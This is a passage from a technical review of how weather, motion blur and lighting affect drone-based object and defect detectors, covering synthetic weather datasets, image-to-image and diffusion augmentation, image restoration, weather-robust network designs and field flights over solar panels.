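| Snow (winter only) | 6,000 | light 0.2–0.4, heavy 0.8–1.0 |
| Falling leaves (autumn only) | 5,997 | light 0.2–0.4, heavy 0.8–1.0 |
| Clear | 4,800 | – |

As in a corruption test, the twins share their content, so a smaller drone or a busier background cannot explain a miss. Pairs also make a comparison more precise. Suppose a model finds 850 of 1,000 objects in clear frames and 700 in foggy ones. With two unrelated sets of images, the standard error of that 15-point difference is about 1.8 points. With pairs, suppose the model loses 160 objects in the fog and gains 10. The standard error is then

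√(160 + 10 − 150² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.012

or 1.2 points. Unrelated images would have to be more than twice as numerous to match that. Both figures assume independent images, however, and 200 frames from one flight look much alike.

The pairs in SynDroneVision-Weather keep the scene's geometry fixed, but for rain, fog and snow, Lenhard and colleagues also weakened the sun, cooled the colours and thickened the clouds. This is realistic, but a rainy pair therefore measures the combined effect of these changes rather than the effect of raindrops alone. The original clear frames show full summer foliage, so the trees in a snowy frame apparently differ from those in its clear counterpart as well. Comparing the snowy frames with the 2,600 clear winter frames in the new dataset could separate the effect of snowfall from that of the season.

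### What the weather cost

The team tested standard YOLO detectors trained on the original rendered images and 7,800 real ones. Because some boxes in drone datasets are imprecise, the main score was mAP25, which accepts a box with an IoU of at least 0.25. Snow lowered mAP25 by 8.1 points and fog by 6.2. Rain lowered it moderately, and falling leaves hardly at all.

The share of drones missed (the false negative rate) rose by 15.8 points in snow and 12.7 in fog, about twice as much as mAP25 fell, while the false discovery rate barely changed. An operator who read only the mAP would therefore underestimate how much detection had worsened. Falling leaves instead added false detections, with little change in mAP.

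Snow lowered mAP50–95 by 12.2 points, more than it lowered mAP50, which suggests that the remaining boxes also fitted less well. The loss on this stricter score also varied more between detectors, with a standard deviation of 5.8 to 7.4 points depending on the weather condition, compared with at most 1.4 for mAP50.

These losses may be overestimated. The clear twins apparently came from the detectors' training or validation images, because the team chose the 15 sequences without regard to the original split. The detectors' familiarity with those images would raise the clear scores and widen the gap between clear and rendered weather. It is less likely to explain why snow and fog did more harm than rain, since all the conditions share the same scenes.

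### Training on rendered weather and testing on real images

Lenhard and colleagues then trained seven YOLO detectors with and without SynDroneVision-Weather and tested them on three datasets of real images. LRDDv1 and LRDDv2 contain distant drones filmed in summer and winter. DUT Anti-UAV is a general dataset that also supplied the 7,800 real training images. The table shows results averaged over the seven detectors.

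| Real test set | mAP50 without → with | False negative rate without → with | False discovery rate without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRDDv1 | 0.441 → 0.569 | 47.3% → 46.9% | 4.0% → 2.3% |
| LRDDv2 | 0.501 → 0.505 | 63.9% → 63.4% | 9.6% → 7.0% |
| DUT Anti-UAV | 0.941 → 0.952 | 9.8% → 5.4% | 2.6% → 4.6% |

On LRDDv1, mAP50 rose for every detector, by 10.4 to 14.1 points (12.7 on average), but the detectors still missed almost half the drones. Lenhard and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to better-fitting boxes and more reliable confidence scores. These improvements are useful for tracking a drone, but they would do little for an inspector whose main worry is that the detector will miss a broken insulator.

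On LRDDv2, four detectors improved and three got worse. On DUT Anti-UAV, the detectors missed fewer drones but made more false detections. Lowering the confidence threshold can have a similar effect, so fewer misses alone don't show that a detector is better.

These results don't establish that the training helps in rain, snow or fog. The real test images show bare trees, snow on the ground and overcast skies, but hardly any visible precipitation or fog. Lenhard and colleagues acknowledge this and call for real recordings in bad weather. Their rendering also leaves out sensor noise and any drops or condensation on the lens, so a detector trained on it would have no training examples of the fogged lenses that Riss and colleagues blamed in their transmission-tower test.

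The gain on LRDDv1 might not come from the weather. Adding SynDroneVision-Weather gave the detectors about 37% more images, and since they trained for 100 passes with or without the additions, the larger set also meant more training. To check this, the team replaced some ordinary rendered images with weather images, keeping the total the same, and repeated the test with five random selections. The replacement brought no consistent benefit on the public test sets. On LRDDv1, mAP50 was 0.578 before and 0.577 after.

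That check used only YOLO-FEDER FusionNet, a detector designed to find drones against trees and buildings. This detector had gained nothing on LRDDv1 even with all the weather images added, so the check cannot explain the 12.7-point gain of the other seven detectors. Explaining that gain would require repeating the check with an ordinary YOLO.

Two recordings from fixed cameras, one pair of seasons each, provide a real counterpart to the rendered pairs. FusionNet's results on them were mixed:

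- At the first site, adding the weather images raised mAP50 from 0.743 to 0.794 in summer, and the swap alone raised it to 0.787. In winter, the added images cut misses from 20.8% to 16.4%.
- At the second site, mAP50 in winter fell from 0.749 to 0.675, although false detections almost disappeared.

The summer result at the first site suggests that variety can matter more than quantity when the rendered scenes resemble the place of use.

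For the smallest drones, image size mattered far more than rendered weather. The detectors shrink each frame to fit 640 by 640 pixels. On LRDDv2, rendered weather raised FusionNet's mAP50 for drones with an area under 256 pixels only from 0.125 to 0.133. Cutting the frames into full-resolution tiles raised it to 0.312 and reduced misses from 73.5% to 43.4%. Tiling also split large drones across tile edges, increased the overall false discovery rate from 23.5% to 42.6%, and took more than four times as long. A team looking for small defects should probably try larger inputs before adding rendered weather.

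### SimD3 and the meaning of a fog setting

SimD3 is larger, with 178,639 rendered images of drones and birds, but only 19,654 of them show bad weather: 10,210 fog, 6,742 snow and 2,702 other conditions. Pandat and colleagues render the same arrangement of objects at a series of rising intensities, rather than in two severity ranges. This could show where a detector begins to fail, much like the ten-level fog experiment described earlier. So far they report only that performance dropped notably in such conditions in preliminary experiments, and they give no scores.

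Tests of SimD3-trained detectors on unfamiliar real images did not examine weather, but they show that a high score on rendered images can be a poor guide to performance on real ones. A YOLOv5m trained and tested on SimD3 had an mAP50 of 0.961. When trained on SimD3 and DUT Anti-UAV together, it scored 0.232 on a long-range collection of real images not used in training.

The same fog setting evidently doesn't produce the same fog in the two datasets, even though both teams use simulators descended from Microsoft's AirSim. SimD3's examples run from light haze to dense fog at settings of 2 to 12%, while SynDroneVision-Weather treats 20 to 40% as light.

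An inspection team can convert an engine's fog setting into visibility by rendering a black-and-white panel at a known distance, with and without fog, under the same lighting. The contrast with fog divided by the contrast without it is the transmission t, which converts to visibility with the formula already used for artificial fog. If the panel is 50 m away and fog reduces its contrast from 200 to 120 units, t is 0.6 and the visibility is about 380 m. The calculation requires brightness values proportional to light, taken before the engine applies its display curve.

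### Rendering an inspection scene

SynDroneVision-Weather and SimD3 are for detecting drones, not defects. SimD3 includes 32,490 images with a bridge setting, but the bridge is only background. Riss and colleagues came closer to inspection by training one of their detectors on simulated towers. *Diffusion-augmented YOLO26-Swin cascaded framework with hybrid SHAP-CAM for autonomous power grid inspection* describes earlier work by Sampedro and colleagues, who tested an insulator-diagnosis system on synthetic images and sequences from real inspections.

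Paired testing of a crack detector would require cracks in the scene. If a designer paints a crack into the texture of a wall, the engine labels it as wall, so the designer has to supply a separate mask. At 1 mm per pixel, a crack 0.3 mm wide covers less than a third of a pixel's width, so the engine must also average several samples within each pixel, or the crack will break into dots that no camera would record.

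The render must also show the asset wet or with material settled on it, not just particles falling around it. Thermal inspection also needs a temperature model, because dimming the sun in the visible image doesn't lower the simulated temperature of a solar cell.

### Weather from image-to-image networks

An image-to-image network avoids the expense of building a detailed 3D model of every tower. It learns the look of fog or snow from example pictures and redraws a clear photograph in that style. It can imitate effects that are hard to write as formulas. Some recent systems generate more than falling rain. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), for example, also generates wet surfaces.

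In inspection, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Efficient Cross-Modality Insulator Augmentation for Multi-Domain Insulator Defect Detection in UAV Images*, turned clear insulator photographs into foggy and snowy ones for training. They train a generator G that turns a clear image x into a foggy one, and a generator F that turns a foggy image y into a clear one. Two further networks try to tell generated images from the examples, which pushes both generators towards realistic results. Nobody has to photograph the same insulator in both conditions, because a penalty called the cycle loss makes each image return to its starting point:

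L_cycle = mean |F(G(x)) − x| + mean |G(F(y)) − y|

The cycle loss discourages large changes to the scene but does little to preserve small defects. Liu and Huang's generator works on images of 256 by 256 pixels. If the round trip erases a defect that covers 20 pixels and is 50 grey levels darker than its surroundings, the penalty is the same as for an unnoticeable error of one grey level over 1,000 pixels, or 1.5% of the image.

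The photographs were 1,152 pixels wide, so a defect 8 pixels wide shrinks to less than 2 pixels before it reaches the generator. A second network then enlarges the result. That network was trained to sharpen images using general photographs, so most of the detail it adds to the defect is guesswork.

The generated weather also came from limited sources. The fog came from the Synthetic Foggy Insulator Dataset, so the network learned to imitate artificial fog. The snow came from summer and winter landscape photographs of Yosemite, which are a poor guide to how snow clings to an insulator.

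Adding the translated images raised a detector's mAP50 from 90.5% to 98.3%. The paper describes the test images as clear, but its complete system's scores are identical to those it reports elsewhere for the foggy dataset. It is therefore unclear whether the gain was on clear or foggy images, and neither dataset offers a test in real fog.

### MD-Insulator

*Weather-Domain Transfer-Based Attention YOLO for Multi-Domain Insulator Defect Detection and Classification* (Liu, Huang and Liu, 2024) presents MD-Insulator, a collection of 16,430 insulator images, 5,318 of them with defects, for work in sun, fog, rain and snow. Its network uses the same cycle in the opposite direction, turning a foggy, rainy or snowy image into a sunny one before inspecting it. This is closer to restoration than to rendering weather for training.

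On a bad-weather test set, the conversion raised recall from 63.5% to 83.6% and precision from 86.4% to 89.1%. But the conversion did poorly on flashover damage, the surface marks left by an electrical discharge. The paper does not explain why, but a network trained to remove a grey veil may also remove faint marks on the porcelain.

The images came almost entirely from the Synthetic Foggy Insulator Dataset, so much of the fog the network learned to remove was artificial. Liu and colleagues describe that dataset as 853 original photographs and their altered copies. If copies of one photograph ended up in both training and test, the scores would be too high. For the same reason, the 99.6% precision that Liu and colleagues report for defects in the foggy dataset is weak evidence of performance on new towers.

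### Diffusion models and real bad weather

Newer systems mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image in many small steps. Some of these models edit a photograph according to a written instruction. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues used one to add fog, rain, snow and darkness to road scenes. For rain, they instructed the model to add heavy rain first and then drops on the lens, an effect missing from SynDroneVision-Weather.

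They tested the detectors in a simulator and on real photographs, training them separately for each. The table gives mAP50 for two detectors, each trained once on clear images only and once on a mix of clear and generated bad-weather images.

| Test images | Faster R-CNN, clear only → mixed | YOLOv10 medium, clear only → mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated fog | 0.635 → 0.781 | 0.395 → 0.493 |
| Real fog | 0.429 → 0.449 | 0.255 → 0.256 |
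| Simulated night | 0.556 → 0.717 | 0.336 → 0.457 |
| Real night | 0.345 → 0.413 | 0.182 → 0.169 |
| Real rain | 0.348 → 0.375 | 0.192 → 0.182 |
| Real snow | 0.413 → 0.435 | 0.224 → 0.215 |
| Real clear | 0.635 → 0.728 | 0.375 → 0.372 |

The large gains in the simulator almost disappeared in real fog. Faster R-CNN improved most on real clear images, so its smaller gains in bad weather may also come from more varied training in general. The experiment used road data, and an insulator detector could behave differently. But it is one of the few experiments here that test generated weather against real weather, and it gives little reason to expect much from the method without further work.

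### Erased and invented defects

A generator can change the objects in an image along with the weather. Gurbindo and colleagues checked their generated images by hand and removed those with missing objects or unrealistic effects. From 4,247 road photographs, they kept 4,137 night versions, 3,799 with snow, 3,449 with rain and 2,981 with fog, rejecting 30% of the foggy images. At five seconds each, checking all 16,988 generated images would take almost 24 hours. A missing pin that covered four pixels would also be much harder to notice than a missing car.

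*FlyAwareV2* avoided this type of diffusion model because it often changed the structure of the scene, so the labels no longer fitted. The paper instead used img2img-turbo, a network it found better at preserving the layout.

*Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models* (2025) makes rendered drone views of people look more like real photographs. It includes a step that erases invented objects and a filter that compares the meaning of each image before and after conversion. Such a filter can detect that a person has become a bush, but a hairline crack probably changes an image's meaning too little for the filter to detect. *Visual Prototype Conditioned Focal Region Generation for UAV-Based Object Detection* (2026) reports that diffusion models still have difficulty with small objects and dense backgrounds in drone images in general.

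Either kind of mistake corrupts the training labels. If the generator erases a crack but the label stays, the model learns to report cracks in sound concrete. If it draws a crack-like line on a sound wall, the model learns to ignore cracks. Some systems invent damage on purpose. For example, *Synthetic Defect Image Generation for Power Line Insulator Inspection* (2026) prompts multimodal models, which handle both text and images, for pictures of faulty insulators. That may help with rare faults, but the invented damage doesn't show what real damage looks like in fog.

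Filtering the images with an existing defect detector would also discard real defects that the weather has made hard to find, and those are the most useful training examples. A safer method is to have the generator redraw only the background and to apply the fog formula to the asset's original pixels. The crack then fades by a known amount and stays in place. This method does not work for rain or snow, which also alter the asset's surface.

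## Restoring the image or changing the network

Adding rendered or generated weather to the training data can help only if someone foresees the conditions and depicts them well. An inspection team can instead clean up each image before detection or choose a network that works better in unfamiliar conditions. Some systems also adapt to a new flight using its unlabelled images.

### Removing haze and blur before detection

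Restoration means processing an image to remove haze, blur or darkness before the model receives it. For haze, the software solves the scattering formula given earlier for the clear image J:

J = (I − A) / t + A

It has to estimate the transmission t from the photograph itself. One common method, the dark channel prior, relies on the fact that most small patches of a clear outdoor photograph contain a pixel that is nearly black in at least one colour channel. If the darkest value in a patch is well above zero, the software blames fog:

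t = 1 − ω × (darkest value in the patch / A)

The setting ω controls how much fog to remove, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

Pale surfaces break this rule. Suppose the software takes 200 as the fog's brightness, and a patch of pale concrete photographed in clear air has values near 120. With ω at 1, t is 0.4 and the concrete turns black. With ω at 0.5, t is 0.7 and the concrete darkens to 86. White porcelain could cause the same error.

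Deblurring software estimates the direction and length of the motion blur, then boosts the patterns that the blur weakened. A pattern that kept 64% of its contrast must be multiplied by about 1.6, which also amplifies the noise. Patterns that the blur erased cannot be recovered. Kiran and colleagues add that no single correction can sharpen the whole image if the drone turned during the exposure. They also think blind deblurring, which estimates the blur from the image alone, is too slow to run on a drone. However, they did not test any deblurring method against their own networks.

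### Why a better-looking image may not help a detector

Researchers mostly judge restoration by image quality, as Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*. A standard measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the restored image and a clean original. Suppose a crack covers 100 pixels of a million-pixel image and is 20 grey levels darker than the concrete. One program smooths away the crack but gets every other pixel right, so its MSE is 0.04 and its PSNR is 62 dB. Another keeps the crack but makes the whole image two grey levels too bright, so its MSE is 4 and its PSNR is 42 dB. The image without the crack scores much better, and most people would see nothing wrong with it.

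Restoration also can't add evidence about the asset in the photograph. If Y is the correct label, X the degraded image and R(X) the restored one, information theory gives

I(Y; R(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much the image reveals about the label. An ideal detector for degraded images would therefore gain nothing from restoration. Real detectors can gain, because restoration may turn an unfamiliar image into one that resembles their training data. The restoration network may also have learned from far more images than the detector, although those images show other surfaces.

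Restoring images can itself cause a distribution shift. Sharpening leaves bright rims along edges, and noise removal can make concrete look waxy. Ordinary training photographs don't show these effects, so a team that uses restoration should probably train the detector on restored images too.

Gupta and colleagues used road photographs to compare image restoration to training on more varied weather. They trained YOLOv5 detectors on clear images alone, on clear and real bad-weather images, or on clear images and images with artificial weather. They tested on a separate collection of real images of rain, fog, snow and sandstorms. They also ran detection on images restored by 17 methods: six for haze, seven for rain and four for snow. The detector trained on real images from all weathers did best, and detection on restored images did worst.

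The comparison put restoration at a disadvantage because the team used restoration methods with pretrained weights but trained the detectors on driving images. The result is a reason for caution about adding an off-the-shelf restoration program to an inspection system, but a program trained on insulator images might do better. When Liu and colleagues converted bad-weather insulator images into sunny ones, as described in the previous section, recall rose by 20 points, though most of the fog was artificial.

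### Training the enhancement with the detector

A restoration program can also learn from the detector's errors. Kariri and Elleithy (2026), in *Improving Object Detection in Generalized Foggy Conditions of Insulator Defect Detection*, put six adjustable filters in front of a YOLOv3 detector to remove fog and adjust white balance, gamma, tone, contrast and sharpness. A small network predicts 15 filter settings from a reduced copy of each image. The filters are differentiable, so the training software can calculate how a small change in any setting would affect the detection error, then adjust the small network to reduce that error. This training doesn't require a clean version of each foggy image.

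Kariri and Elleithy tested the system on UPID, a public collection of 6,860 insulator images, and kept 678 of them for testing. They made ten foggy versions of each training image.

| Configuration | Recall | Precision | mAP50 | mAP50–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog in training, no filters | 90.2% | 97.3% | 92.9% | 67.2% |
| Filters, no fog in training | 92.8% | 96.6% | 92.4% | 64.8% |
| Filters and fog in training | 99.7% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 81.1% |

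The full system missed far fewer insulators, but these scores don't measure performance in fog because the team added no fog to the test images. UPID does include some real foggy photographs. In the examples shown, what appears to be the detector's confidence in a faulty insulator rose from 84% to 99%, but the paper gives no separate recall for such images.

The table also lacks a detector with neither filters nor fog training. The paper repeats the first row's scores elsewhere under the name of the plain detector, so it is unclear whether that detector trained on fog. If it didn't, the comparison can't separate the benefit of the filters from the benefit of training on foggy images.

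Most of the improvement apparently came from stronger local contrast. Contrast and sharpening together raised mAP50 from 92.9% to 98.8%, while a single filter, apparently defogging, raised it only to 93.1%. This makes sense because the test set was mostly ordinary photographs.

On the Synthetic Foggy Insulator Dataset (SFID), the full system had a recall of 99.1% and an mAP50–95 of 80.9%. Kariri and Elleithy list other detectors with mAP50–95 scores of up to 87.2%, but these scores come from separate papers whose training and test splits may differ. They also note that SFID contains mostly large, well-defined insulators. *FINet*, the project that produced SFID, made its fog with a method based on the dark channel prior. The defogging filter uses the same prior, so it may remove this fog more easily than real fog.

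On an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, the system took 38 milliseconds per image, or about 26 images per second. That is fast enough for checking photographs after a flight, but a drone's onboard computer would probably be slower. Kariri and Elleithy write that the enhancement adds no computation, but they don't report the detector's speed without it.

### Insulator networks for bad weather

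*Fog-Adaptive-YOLO* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves the correction inside the detector. Its module works on feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly each part of an image matches a learned pattern, such as an edge. The module averages each map over the whole image and over small neighbourhoods, then uses the averages to calculate a weight between 0 and 1. The weights are meant to be low for maps that respond mainly to fog and high for maps that respond to defects.

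The network's mAP50 was 65.4% on the team's own foggy insulator images, 60.3% on the public set IDID_FOG and 80.2% on WM-FOG, which the paper describes as real-world. The collections contain different images, so the higher score on WM-FOG doesn't show that real fog is easier. Another insulator network, *RDA-YOLO*, was tested at five severities of artificial fog generated from estimated depth maps.

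Training on clear images alone gives a stricter test of a network's design. Benelmostafa, Aitelhaj and Medromi (2025) did this in *YOLOv8-eRFD-AP*, then tested their insulator detector on rain, fog and snow. The design preserves more detail when the network shrinks its feature maps, and an attention module emphasises useful features. It also uses normalization perturbation, which randomly changes the mean and spread of feature maps during training. In its usual form, the change is

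x′ = α × (x − μ) + β × μ

Here μ is the mean of a feature map, and α and β are random numbers near 1. Fog over a flat wall has a similar effect on pixel values, because it reduces their spread and shifts their mean. Training can therefore include fog-like changes without foggy images. Rain streaks and snow on an insulator change the image in more complicated ways.

The detector's mAP50 was 92.0% in clear weather, 85.2% in rain and 73.1% in snow; the paper's abstract gives no fog score. Its lead over the best rival grew from 2.7% in clear weather to 10.3% in rain and 13.3% in snow. This is better evidence of weather tolerance than the results for DetectorX, a damage detector whose lead stayed about the same on degraded images. The network was also trained without artificial weather, so it could not have learned the quirks of a weather generator.

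The weather in the test set, IDID_Weather, may still be artificial. The abstract mentions real-world challenges but does not give the source of the images. The name resembles that of EPRI's *Insulator Defect Image Dataset* (2020), a labelled collection from a US electricity research institute, which suggests that someone added weather to EPRI's images. The snow result is therefore weak evidence about insulators with real snow on them.

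### Quantile activation for blurred crops

Kiran and colleagues changed a smaller part of the network, the activation function, which transforms the values in each feature map. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Blur weakens the network's response to fine texture. If it pushes the response below zero, ReLU erases what remains. Their alternative adds a second path based on rank:

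output = ReLU(x) + λ × Q(x)

Q normalises the values from one image, ranks them, and replaces each with the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution. The network learns the weight λ, which starts at 0.1.

Suppose a feature that responds to weeds has the values −0.9, −0.7, −0.6, −0.4 and −0.1 at five places in a blurred image. ReLU turns all five into zero. Q uses their ranks to turn them into about −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28, so later layers can still identify the place that looks most like weeds. Ranking can't help if blur has made the five values equal or changed their order. The ReLU path is still useful because Q ranks some patch highest even in a field without weeds.

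The team tested this on Agriculture-Vision 2021, a collection of aerial crop images in visible and near-infrared light. They used 18,334 validation images and eight classes, such as weed clusters and nutrient deficiency. They trained the same type of network with and without quantile activation, and trained each version either on sharp images alone or on both sharp and blurred images. In the blur training, a "teacher" copy of the network labels the sharp image while the "student" labels its blurred version. Training penalises the student for mistakes and for disagreeing with the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's.

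| Activation and training | Sharp | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, sharp only | 0.356 | 0.256 | 0.126 | 0.115 |
| Quantile, sharp only | 0.418 | 0.350 | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| ReLU, blur training | 0.359 | 0.321 | 0.288 | 0.204 |
| Quantile, blur training | 0.380 | 0.338 | 0.310 | 0.244 |

Quantile activation improved mIoU more than blur training only at severity 2, although Kiran and colleagues call it the dominant factor. At that severity, it raised the mIoU of the sharp-trained ReLU network by 0.094, compared with 0.065 for blur training. At severity 3, blur training added 0.162 and quantile activation 0.068. At severity 4, blur training added 0.089 and quantile activation 0.076.

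They also describe the combination as the best at every severity, but at severity 2 the sharp-trained quantile network and SegFormer, the transformer network mentioned earlier, both scored higher, SegFormer with 0.351. Blur training also lowered the quantile network's score on sharp images from 0.418 to 0.380.

Part of the quantile network's advantage is unrelated to blur. With sharp training, it already led by 0.062 on sharp images, and it led by 0.068 to 0.094 on blurred ones. With blur training, its lead stayed near 0.02 until severity 4, where it reached 0.040. The simulation also dims the images, and Q's normalisation cancels uniform dimming of a feature map, so some of the gain may come from handling brightness rather than blur.

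The largest relative gains were in rare or finely textured classes. At severity 4, quantile activation raised the sharp-trained network's IoU for weed clusters from 0.029 to 0.137, which is still far too low for a useful weed map. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow, but they come from resampling the test images and do not measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

### Checking severity 3 against a real flight

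As noted earlier, the flight that Kiran and colleagues match to severity 3, at 5 to 10 m/s and 1/500 s, covers only 10 to 20 mm during the exposure. They describe the ground sampling distance of drone imagery only as less than a metre, but a few values show how much blur this movement could cause:

| Ground sampling distance | Blur from forward motion |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 10–20 pixels |
| 1 cm | 1–2 pixels |
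| 10 cm | 0.1–0.2 pixels |

A survey of whole fields is unlikely to use 1 mm pixels. For rotation to cause a 10-pixel blur instead, a camera with a focal length of 8,000 pixels would have to turn at about 36° per second, and one with a focal length of 2,000 pixels at about 143° per second. A camera on a working gimbal should rarely turn that fast during a steady survey.

In a second experiment, the team replaced the complex motion with straight-line blur at severity 3. They tested eight directions, which amount to four because opposite directions produce the same blur. The sharp-trained ReLU network averaged 0.269, compared with 0.126 under the complex motion. The sharp-trained quantile network did best, at 0.358, ahead of the blur-trained version at 0.339. The two simulations may differ in more than rotation, but this result, too, suggests that forward motion alone did not cause most of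 the loss. An ordinary crop survey flown at 5 to 10 m/s with a 1/500 s exposure would probably produce images much closer to the sharp ones than to severity 3.

### Solar panels at unfamiliar sites

Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DD-LIVM*, tested a network on real images from new sites. They collected 7,078 thermal and visible images of solar panels, with 7,297 defects, in nine settings across four cities. The settings differ in background, camera, flight height, air temperature and sunlight. For each test, they trained the network on eight settings and tested it on the ninth. The experiment does not include rain, fog or snow. It also can't measure the effect of sunlight alone, because several conditions change at once.

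The network combines two foundation models, one for thermal images and one for visible images. Foundation models are large networks that have already learned general features from very large image collections. Thermal images show the heat from every type of defect in the study, but often not its cause. Visible images can show dirt or grass, but a failed diode leaves no visible mark. If both models train together from the start, the visible-image model may learn to associate the diode fault with an irrelevant part of the background.

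Zhu and colleagues therefore alternate three training steps. They first switch off the visible model and train the thermal one to find hotspots and sort them into four shapes. They then switch off the thermal model and train the visible one on the six defect types it can detect. Finally, they train both together on all ten types. Without this procedure, average accuracy fell from 87.7% to 77.5%.

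This "accuracy" is the share of predicted boxes that overlap a real defect and are labeled with the correct defect type, so missed defects don't lower it. The mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.4, which does reflect missed defects, was 80.6%, compared with 64.7% for the best competing method.

Six of the nine new settings also had the same site terrain as a setting that stayed in the training data, and at least one of these pairs came from a single solar station. Average accuracy was 90% on these six and 83% on the other three. The lower figure is probably a better guide to performance at a new site.

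The complete system takes 0.85 seconds per pair of images on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so a survey with 1,000 pairs would take about 14 minutes. It runs on a server after the flight.

### Adapting to a new flight

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled images from the new conditions to adjust a model already in use. A simple version updates the network's normalisation. Many networks subtract a stored mean from each feature map and divide the result by a stored standard deviation, both calculated during training. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4, a value of 10 for sound concrete becomes 0, and a value of 18 for a crack becomes 2.

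If fog halves each pixel value and adds 8, values of 10 and 18 become 13 and 17. Normalizing them with the stored mean of 10 and standard deviation of 4 gives 0.75 and 1.75, so the crack stands out half as much as before. Recalculating the mean and standard deviation from the foggy images gives 13 and 2, which restores the normalized values to 0 and 2. Recalculation also amplifies noise, and it can cause errors when the assets themselves have changed. If most of the new images show badly cracked walls, for example, cracks stand out less after normalization.

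Another method, domain-adversarial learning, uses unlabelled foggy images during training. A second network learns to tell foggy images from clear ones using the detector's internal features, while the detector learns to make those features indistinguishable. Kariri and Elleithy warn that this training can be unstable and depends heavily on the second network. It could also make sound and faulty insulators harder to tell apart if the foggy images contained more faults than the clear ones.

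DD-LIVM adapts by choosing among 20 detection heads, the final parts of the network that draw the boxes and label them. Zhu and colleagues save heads of two designs at different stages of training. At a new site, the software runs each head on the unlabelled images, pastes a known defect of the same type near each detection, and runs the head again. It then keeps the head whose boxes change least.

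This selection method raised average accuracy to 87.7%, from 85.6% for the final head of the better design. The gain was about four points in each of two settings and zero in three others. The images come from real solar stations, but the method is weak in that it measures stability only on defects a head has already found. A head that detects only the most obvious defects could appear very stable, and the accuracy score would not reveal the problem because it also ignores missed defects.

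## Flights over real assets at different hours and speeds

A new solar station differs from the old ones in its panels, background and camera as well as its light. Flying the same route over the same panels several times in one day keeps most of these fixed, so a change in recall probably comes from the sun, the temperature or the flight settings.

### Sixty solar panels in Cyprus

*Optimal Aerial Imaging Parameters for UAV-Based Inspection and Maintenance of Photovoltaic Installations* (Vourkos, Christoforou and colleagues, 2025) reports 84 drone flights over 60 solar panels in central Cyprus in mid-July 2025. The panels faced south at a 25° tilt, and the drone filmed them with a thermal and a visible-light camera at the same time. The flights covered 21 combinations of height (2 to 12 m), camera tilt (from 10° below the horizontal to straight down), sideways angle and speed (1 to 2.6 m/s),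 each flown at four times of day.

Two YOLOv11 detectors then processed the video. One was trained on 14,000 thermal images to detect hot junction boxes (where a panel's cables join), hot spots under bird droppings, and partial and full cell failures. The other was trained on 24,000 visible-light images to classify panels as dusty or clean. The reference was a manual inspection with a handheld thermal camera, which found 57 dusty panels, 60 hot junction boxes, 39 bird droppings, 26 partial cell failures and 3 full ones.

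The table gives recall at a height of 4 m and a speed of 1 m/s, with the camera 30° below the horizontal. The last row is for dust at 8 m and 45°. The second row, calculated from the sun's position, compares the direct sunlight on the panels with what a panel squarely facing the sun would get.

| | Morning (09:30) | Midday (13:30) | Afternoon (15:30) | Late afternoon (19:00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
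| Sun above the horizon | 43° | 75° | 53° | 11° |
| Direct sunlight on the panels | 64% | 98% | 78% | 4% |
| Partial cell failures | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Full cell failures | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hot junction boxes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bird droppings | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Dust | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dust, 8 m and 45° | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

In the late afternoon, the thermal camera detected no partial or full cell failures in any of the 21 combinations, whatever the camera angle. Average recall for partial failures across all 21 fell from 0.68 in the morning to 0.37 at midday, 0.31 in the afternoon and zero in the late afternoon. Average recall for dust, which the visible-light camera detected, hardly changed and was highest (0.94) in the late afternoon.

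### When the defect cools

At 19:00 the sun was only about 2° above the plane of the panels, and it passed behind them before that hour's flights ended. The faulty cells barely warm up in such weak light, like the solar hotspot at dusk in the first section.

Del Prado Santamaría, Benatto and colleagues (2025) measured this cooling directly in an experiment in Denmark. For *Influence of irradiance and drone altitude in infrared thermography inspections*, they photographed panels with known defects at several levels of irradiance, the solar power that reaches each square metre. *Frame Conditions for Thermography Inspections of Photovoltaic Plants* (Spataru, 2025) reports the same group's results for 43 panels, at irradiances from 200 to over 800 W/m² and heights from 8 to 20 m. The team made many of the defects deliberately, for instance by cracking cells under load or cutting the ribbons that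 connect them.

| Defect | Largest temperature difference | Lowest irradiance at which it was identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Sand over a large area | 61 °C | 200 W/m² |
| Shorted bypass diode | 45–48 °C | 200 W/m² |
| Broken cell connections | 0.2–3.6 °C | 600 W/m² |
| Cracked cells | 1.4–1.5 °C | 600 W/m², with difficulty |

A bypass diode lets current skip a group of shaded cells, and when it shorts, the group stops contributing power. Areas with this fault or heavy soiling stayed more than 10 °C warmer than their surroundings at an irradiance of 200 W/m². The cracked cells were hard to detect even in strong sun, because the cells of a healthy panel also differed by about 1.5 °C. Del Prado Santamaría and colleagues report that height mattered much less than irradiance, although heavy soiling appeared 5 to 10 °C cooler from higher up because each pixel averaged over more of the panel.

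These results describe temperatures and visible patterns, not a detector's recall, but they make the Cyprus collapse more plausible. They also show that the minimum irradiance for thermal inspection depends on the defect, so a single threshold of 600 W/m² is too simple. The team has published its images as *DTU PV plant* (2025), so others could measure a detector's recall on them at each irradiance.

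In the late-afternoon flights in Cyprus, recall for hot junction boxes rose with height, averaging 0.00 at 2 m, 0.01 at 4 m, 0.26 at 8 m and 0.69 at 12 m. Cooling doesn't fully explain these results, because flying higher doesn't make a box warmer. The highest flights may have come first in the hour, while the boxes were still warm, or the wider view may have changed how the camera turned temperatures into colours.

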